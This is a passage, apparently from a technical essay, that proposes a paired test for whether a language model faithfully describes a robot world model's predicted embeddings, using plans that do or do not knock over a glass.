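A description can also leave out weak evidence. If the embedding is three times as likely when the glass is about to fall as when it isn't, the odds of a fall rise to 1/3, a 25% chance. The most likely description is still that the glass stays standing. A supervisor would want to know about the 25%, so it would help to ask the language model for a probability or to sample many descriptions, as with the decoded cups.

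Overall accuracy can't reveal either problem. A better test would change the embedding, keep the prompt the same, and compare the text with what really happens, using pairs as MVP does:

1. Set up a scene and find two plans for it, one that knocks the glass over and one that doesn't. Run both on the real robot, restoring the scene in between, and record the results.
2. Use the world model to predict the embeddings for each plan, starting from the same first image.
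3. Give each set of predicted embeddings to the language model with the same prompt. The prompt must not mention the planned actions, because the language model could guess the result from those.
4. Ask people who have watched the recordings whether each description is correct. Count a pair only if both descriptions are.

A language model that ignored the embeddings would give both plans in a pair the same description and get no pairs right. One that chose randomly between "falls" and "stands" for each plan would get a quarter of the pairs right.

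The researchers should then repeat the test with embeddings of the recorded results in place of the predicted ones. If the descriptions become correct, the predictor probably caused the earlier mistakes. If they stay wrong, either the encoder leaves the glass's movement out of the embedding or the language model fails to read it, and a probe could again help to distinguish the two. The scenes should also include rare accidents, because a language model's expectations are most likely to be wrong about them.
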